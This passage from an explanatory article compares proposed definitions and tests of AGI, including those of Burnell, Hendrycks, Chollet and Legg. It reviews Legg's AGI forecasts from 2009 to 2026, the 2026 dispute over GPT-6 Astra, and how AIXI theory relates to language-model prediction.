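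This is a minimum, like the thresholds in the Levels, but with a different comparison group. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a US high-school degree. These people are much the same group as "skilled adults" for everyday conversation, but not for legal knowledge, where a system could easily know more than the median high-school graduate and much less than the median lawyer. A system above the median on all ten faculties might therefore still fall short of Competent AGI.

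Averaging can still hide weaknesses within each faculty. Memory, for instance, includes both general knowledge and the ability to remember particular events. If testers simply combine the scores, an encyclopaedic knowledge of facts could mask a very poor memory for events. Burnell and colleagues say that a more sophisticated statistical model might give better results than simple aggregation, but they don't settle on one.

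When the researchers published the plan, it still needed work before it could be used as a test. The paper's profiles describe hypothetical systems, and the researchers found large gaps in the existing benchmarks for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. They also describe their choice of these ten faculties as a hypothesis, and say that researchers still need to establish how each one relates to real-world performance.

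### A rival test with scores

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues had already published scores for real systems in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their score covers ten domains, each worth 10%, and leaves out physical skills. The domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but nothing for storing new long-term memories.

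No domain can contribute more than 10%, so superhuman mathematics can't compensate for a bad memory. The AGI threshold of 100% therefore sets a floor in every domain. Below 100%, the score is an ordinary average and can mislead in the same way as the 75.3 in the ten-task example. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage, and recommend publishing the whole profile. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system with such a gap could count as generally intelligent.

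Legg described a similar gap to Patel in 2023. He said language models had something like working memory in the text they were processing, and learned slowly during training, but had nothing like the human ability to hear a name once and remember it the next day. He thought closing the gap would require a change in architecture, but he saw no fundamental obstacle.

The two groups disagree about tools. Hendrycks and colleagues regard attaching a search engine to a model as a workaround that hides the model's weak memory. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and people will use the system as a whole. They concede that a history test then measures the ability to search, and say that the people the system is compared with should at least have the same tools. Their approach is better for predicting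 what a product can do, but it makes a weakness like GPT-5's easier to miss.

Burnell and colleagues also criticise existing tests, including this one, for incomplete coverage and weak comparisons with humans. The second criticism is fair, because a score of 57% is the share of available points a system earned, not the share of people it outperforms. Hendrycks and colleagues also accept that different graders may give different scores.

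### Skill and learning

Chollet objected to tests of this kind on more basic grounds, arguing that skill is not intelligence. Developers can "buy" skill by building in knowledge or adding training data. He describes a table that responds to each new situation by looking up the most similar one it has stored. With unlimited examples, it could master any video game, but it could not handle anything unlike those examples.

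Chollet instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills, taking into account how much each task differs from those it has met before. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice on unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

This objection applies only partly to universal intelligence. An agent that learns slowly loses reward while it learns, which lowers its score. But Legg's formula doesn't penalize built-in knowledge, which is why a table of AIXI's actions can score so well.

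The Levels are more exposed to this objection because a percentile doesn't measure how much training a system needed to reach it. Morris and colleagues cite Chollet and want an AGI benchmark to include learning new skills, and Burnell and colleagues make learning one of their ten faculties. If a system had to reach a minimum score in every faculty, one that couldn't learn would fail however much it knew. That answers the lookup table case well, but a system that needed a million times more practice than a person could still get full credit for its other skills.

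Chollet's definition has the same problems as the other two. It requires a subjective value for each task, and it measures complexity on a fixed universal computer, as Legg's does. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is only that.

Efficiency is also hard to measure. In Chollet's own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the solver sees a few examples of one grid of symbols turning into another and must apply the same rule to a new grid. AI systems now score close to the maximum on the first version, and *PotARCin* (2026) tests whether they have learned each rule well enough to reuse it in closely related problems. A later version, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), puts the system in an unfamiliar environment where it has to discover both the rules and the goal. The score depends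 on the square of the system's efficiency relative to a human baseline, so a system that takes twice as many actions gets a quarter of the credit for that level. But this counts only the experience a system gains during the test, not its earlier training.

Chollet accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when the task itself is the goal. A percentile on accounting tasks is a reasonable measure of whether a machine can do the work accountants do today, however the machine acquired its skill. It is a much poorer guide to how well the machine would perform if the work changed.

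## What does Legg expect, and when?

In December 2025 Legg said there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. He had named that year for more than a decade, but he now meant minimal AGI, the lowest of three stages. The other two are full AGI and artificial superintelligence (ASI).

### Minimal AGI, full AGI and ASI

Legg described the stages to the mathematician Hannah Fry in the Google DeepMind podcast *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). He defined minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do at least the cognitive things people can typically do. If the bar were lower, a machine could qualify while failing at things we expect of almost anyone, and if it were much higher, many people would fail to meet it too.

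He had outlined a test to Patel in 2023 and now made it more specific. A system first attempts thousands of tasks for which typical human performance is known, and a single failure rules it out. If it passes, a team, which may look inside the system, spends a month or two searching for a cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't. If the team finds none, Legg would call the system minimal AGI for most practical purposes.

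Full AGI covers everything human minds can do, including inventing new theories in physics and composing great symphonies. Legg treats it as a separate stage because a machine could match typical people and still be unable to do what Einstein or Mozart did. He offered Fry no test for it. Hassabis has suggested asking whether an AI could arrive at general relativity from what Einstein knew in the early 1900s. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, presents this as a test for ASI. On Legg's scale, the test fits full AGI better, since a human has already done what it requires.

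ASI is a general system far beyond what humans can reach. Legg said that every definition of it he had tried had significant problems.

Genewein and colleagues equate minimal AGI with Competent AGI, Level 2 of DeepMind's scale. The two are close, but a system could meet either standard without meeting the other. Competent AGI requires the median performance of skilled adults on most tasks, while minimal AGI requires only typical human performance, but on every task the testers can think of. A system that outperformed most accountants and programmers but couldn't count the lines meeting at a point in a diagram might be Competent AGI and still fail Legg's test. One that could do everything a typical person can, but did specialist work worse than most specialists, could pass Legg's test and fall short of Competent AGI.

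Legg doesn't think minimal AGI would necessarily revolutionise the world, because typical people don't invent successors to quantum theory. But he expects AI to take on much more paid cognitive work within a few years, so that 20 software engineers might do what once took 100.

### The forecasts from 2009 to 2026

In December 2009 Legg reviewed his predictions in a blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. For ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. He now replaced that date with a log-normal distribution, a bell curve stretched towards later dates, with its peak in 2025 and its mean in 2028. In *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, the blogger Al Fin (2009) gave Legg's 90% interval as 2018 to 2036.

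| Date | Where | Target | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | Blog | "Roughly human level AGI" | Peak 2025, mean 2028 | 90% between 2018 and 2036 |
| 2011 | Written interview | Human-level machine intelligence | 2018 / 2028 / 2050 | 10% / 50% / 90% |
| December 2011 | Blog | Human-level AGI | Peak 2025, mean 2028 | Same curve as in 2009 |
| October 2023 | Interview with Patel | AGI, meaning what people can typically do | By 2028 | 50% |
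| December 2025 | Interview with Fry | Minimal AGI | By 2028 | 50% |
| December 2025 | Interview with Fry | Full AGI | Three to six years after minimal AGI | None given |
| September 2026 | *Financial Times* | Minimal AGI | By 2028 | 50% |

Legg's predicted date barely changed between 2009 and September 2026, but his target became more precise. "Roughly human level" could describe a machine whose brilliance at some things makes up for being poor at others, which minimal AGI doesn't allow. But "human level" might also have included the exceptional achievements that Legg now reserves for full AGI. He called the phrase "rather vague" himself in 2011, so nobody can say whether minimal AGI is a higher or lower standard. When Fry asked about his forecast for minimal AGI, Legg pointed to his 2009 blog, so he regards it as the same prediction.

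Repeating "50% by 2028" is also different from sticking to the 2009 curve, because each year without AGI lowers the curve's remaining chance of AGI by 2028. If the curve starts at the end of 2009, it gives about a 63% chance of AGI by the end of 2028. With no AGI by October 2023, that chance falls to about 49%, almost exactly what Legg told Patel. It falls to about 35% by December 2025 and about 28% by September 2026. Legg stayed at 50%, so he had become more optimistic than his original forecast.

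The curve also reaches 90% in about 2036, but in the 2011 interview Legg gave 2050 as his 90% date. Either he was less certain than the curve implied, or he answered without consulting it.

"By 2028" probably means by the end of 2028, because Legg joked to Patel that someone would tell him in 2029 that he had been wrong.

In a second forecast, made in December 2011, Legg expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, and would also be able to solve simple new problems. By 2019 separate systems had learned rudimentary versions of the basic skills, but nobody had combined them all. DeepMind's Gato, a single model that handled images, text, video games and robot actions, followed in 2022, so if Gato counts as a proto-AGI, Legg's forecast was a few years too early.

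### The 2026 dispute over whether AGI has arrived

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that the AGI era had begun. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also said that AGI had arrived and cited Astra as evidence. Legg told the *Financial Times* in September that these claims were premature.

Legg argued partly from OpenAI's own definition of AGI, a system that can do most economically valuable cognitive work, and thought Astra fell short of it, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese news report on the interview. This was his judgement of an impressive system, and he did not base it on a completed test.

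It is easier to show that a system fails Legg's own definition than that it meets it, because one clear failure on a typical human task is enough. Legg, Hassabis and Google's James Manyika write in the DeepMind Institute's launch essay that current systems still fail at some basic tasks. If that is right, nobody has built minimal AGI. But Brockman could still be right by OpenAI's definition, since a system might do most paid cognitive work while failing at a few things anyone can do.

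The Institute opened on 16 September 2026 and publishes essays on AGI and its effects on society. Legg is its managing editor. Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, writes that the Institute aims to make complex research accessible to the public. Its essays do not represent Google's official view.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that the launch essay defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. That sounds more like full AGI than the minimal AGI in Legg's forecast. Legg had complained to Fry that when people gave him dates for AGI very different from his own, they were often using another definition, and that he sometimes agreed with them about what would happen.

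### Why 2028?

Legg told Patel that he formed his view around 2001, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The book convinced him that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. Algorithms that could exploit this growth would become more valuable, so people would work harder to find them. Better algorithms would in turn make computers and data more valuable, which would attract more investment. Legg calculated that during the 2020s researchers would be able to train a model on far more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. He expected big advances at that point, and eventually AGI.

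The first part of this argument has held up well. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year, spending on hardware by 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. The combined factor is about 11 a year, which they round down to 10.

The last step is much weaker, because the fact that a person becomes generally intelligent on one lifetime's data doesn't establish how much a machine needs if it learns less efficiently. By 2023 developers were already training language models on trillions of words or word fragments, far more than anyone could read, and Legg still saw basic gaps in the models' abilities. He acknowledged to Patel that research often runs into unexpected problems and said he wouldn't be surprised if AGI took longer.

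Legg based these forecasts on trends in computing and data, and on his judgement of how hard the remaining problems are. He didn't derive them from the universal intelligence measure, and he never estimated a person's score on it or projected when a machine would reach that score.

### Prediction as most of the way to AIXI

Legg uses the theory to explain why today's methods might work. AIXI, the ideal agent that scores highest on his measure, combines Solomonoff induction with a reward signal and a search through possible actions. Legg therefore told Patel that anyone with an extremely good sequence predictor has already solved much of the problem. He thinks large language models fit this description, because they learn to predict text and can then serve as the basis for agents. In his thesis, he had suggested testing a system's intelligence by how well it compresses text, which depends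 on predicting it.

A simple case shows why training on prediction can produce something like Solomonoff induction. Suppose half the coins in a bag are fair and half have two heads. Someone repeatedly draws a coin, tosses it three times and has a neural network predict each toss before seeing the result. After two heads, the third toss is heads 90% of the time, because the coin is now probably two-headed. The network gets the best average score by predicting heads with 90% probability, which is also the answer Bayes' rule gives, so it can learn to match the rule without anyone programming it in.

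If the training sequences came from random computer programs instead of coins, the ideal prediction would be Solomonoff's. Genewein and colleagues cite Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) for the claim that this kind of training could, in principle, reach that ideal. They also cite other research suggesting that the predictor could do most of what AIXI does.

This supports Legg's analogy, but only if the network is large enough, the training method is powerful enough and the data is right. Language models learn mostly from human writing, so they approximate the mixture of sources behind that writing rather than all computable sources. That may make them more useful to people, but it is a different ideal. The thesis's proof that no short program can learn to predict every fairly simple sequence does not rule out the analogy, because a trained model contains billions of learned numbers and so is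 not a short program.

Turning a predictor into an agent can also go wrong. Suppose a model learns from the records of doctors who prescribed a drug only after a blood test, but the records leave out the test results. The model learns, correctly, that patients who received the drug usually had the disease. If it then prescribes the drug itself, it may take its own prescription as evidence that the patient has the disease. Genewein and colleagues call such errors self-delusions and list them among the problems that might require major changes to current methods. They conclude that the theory gives some reason to think the current approach could reach ASI, but that the arguments are incomplete and inconclusive.

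### The gaps Legg named

In 2023 Legg told Patel that language models lacked rapid memory for specific events, an understanding of streaming video, factual reliability, careful step-by-step reasoning and search. He considered search essential for creativity. DeepMind's AlphaGo had found its famous move 37 in 2016 by exploring an option that human players would rarely choose, whereas language models mostly blended material from their training data.

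Models have improved greatly at search and reasoning, and can now work through problems step by step and compare many possible answers. Among AI's results from 2026, Genewein and colleagues list a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum speed-ups, and a proof that a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations for moving fluids can break down in finite time. Very few people could have produced either proof. AI is therefore doing some of what Legg requires for full AGI before it has met his conditions for minimal AGI.

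The gap in memory remains, and in 2025 Legg described it to Fry as a weakness in continual learning, the ability to pick up skills over a long period, as people do in a new job. He thought a solution might be to store new information separately and gradually train it into the model. Genewein and colleagues, whose report cites work from as late as November 2026, still list continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning as clear limitations. They think made-up facts are less of a problem in newer models, but can't rule out that the cause is fundamental.

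Legg also complained in 2025 that models were weak at visual reasoning. They recognised a red car and a blue car but struggled to identify which was bigger when one was further away. He expected the right training data to fix much of this. According to Constantin, Legg and his co-authors at the DeepMind Institute wrote in September 2026 that they expected the remaining gaps in AI systems to close soon.

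### From AGI to ASI

Genewein and colleagues ask what might follow once machines reach human level. They would count a system as artificial superintelligence (ASI) only if it outperformed tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and finished in perhaps a tenth of the time. It would have to do this in virtually every field, so AlphaGo, which only plays Go, doesn't qualify.

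The experts in this comparison may use only the technology of 2010. Without a cut-off, the standard would keep rising as people got better tools, and in theory experts could beat any ASI by building one themselves and giving it the problem.

The report describes four routes to ASI: more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, large groups of cooperating AGIs, and AI that improves AI. In 2011 Legg expected human engineers to make the first human-level system superhuman. He thought it would then probably improve itself, either very fast or hardly at all. In 2026 he and his co-authors still leave both outcomes open.

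Legg is much surer that machines can become far more intelligent than people. He repeated to Fry his 2008 argument about the brain's physical limits, this time comparing the brain with a 200-megawatt data centre. The comparison shows that intelligence can go well beyond the human level, but not how soon machines will get there.

Universal AI, the theoretical limit that AIXI describes, is at the far end of the scale. Genewein and colleagues use the Legg-Hutter score to place AGI, ASI and Universal AI on one continuum, but say that they don't mean this literally. Since the score has no natural break between AGI and ASI, they see no need for an exact threshold as long as ASI scores significantly higher. They also use the score to compare AIXI with specialised systems. A specialised system may outperform AIXI on a particular benchmark, but given the same training data, AIXI must eventually do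 better as the range of tasks grows.

They accept that "all computable tasks" may be too broad a standard. It could be limited to tasks that interest humans now or will in the future, but a strict limit would invalidate many of the guarantees about AIXI. A less drastic option would be to give those tasks extra weight.

Legg's original formula might place an ASI only slightly higher on the continuum than a much less useful system that is good at simple environments. A system becomes an ASI by outperforming experts at human tasks, but the formula gives most of those tasks almost no weight because they are so complex. Giving human tasks more weight would solve this, but the score would then depend on someone's choice of tasks.

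Genewein and colleagues admit several other shortcomings. Brute-force approximations of AIXI need rapidly growing computing power for each modest improvement. AIXI also can't represent itself, or another agent of the same kind, as part of its environment, because it considers only computable environments and is not itself computable. According to Genewein and colleagues, Meulemans and colleagues addressed the second shortcoming in 2025 with a version of the theory in which an agent's possible environments can include other universal agents. That version does not supply a practical algorithm.

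The report is rather mild about the choice of reference machine. Genewein and colleagues note that researchers often consider it irrelevant in the limit, and add that it may matter in practice. Hutter had already helped prove that a bad choice can ruin AIXI's performance. As a possible remedy, he and his co-authors suggest training a predictor on as much data as possible from interesting sources, though people would have to decide which sources are interesting.
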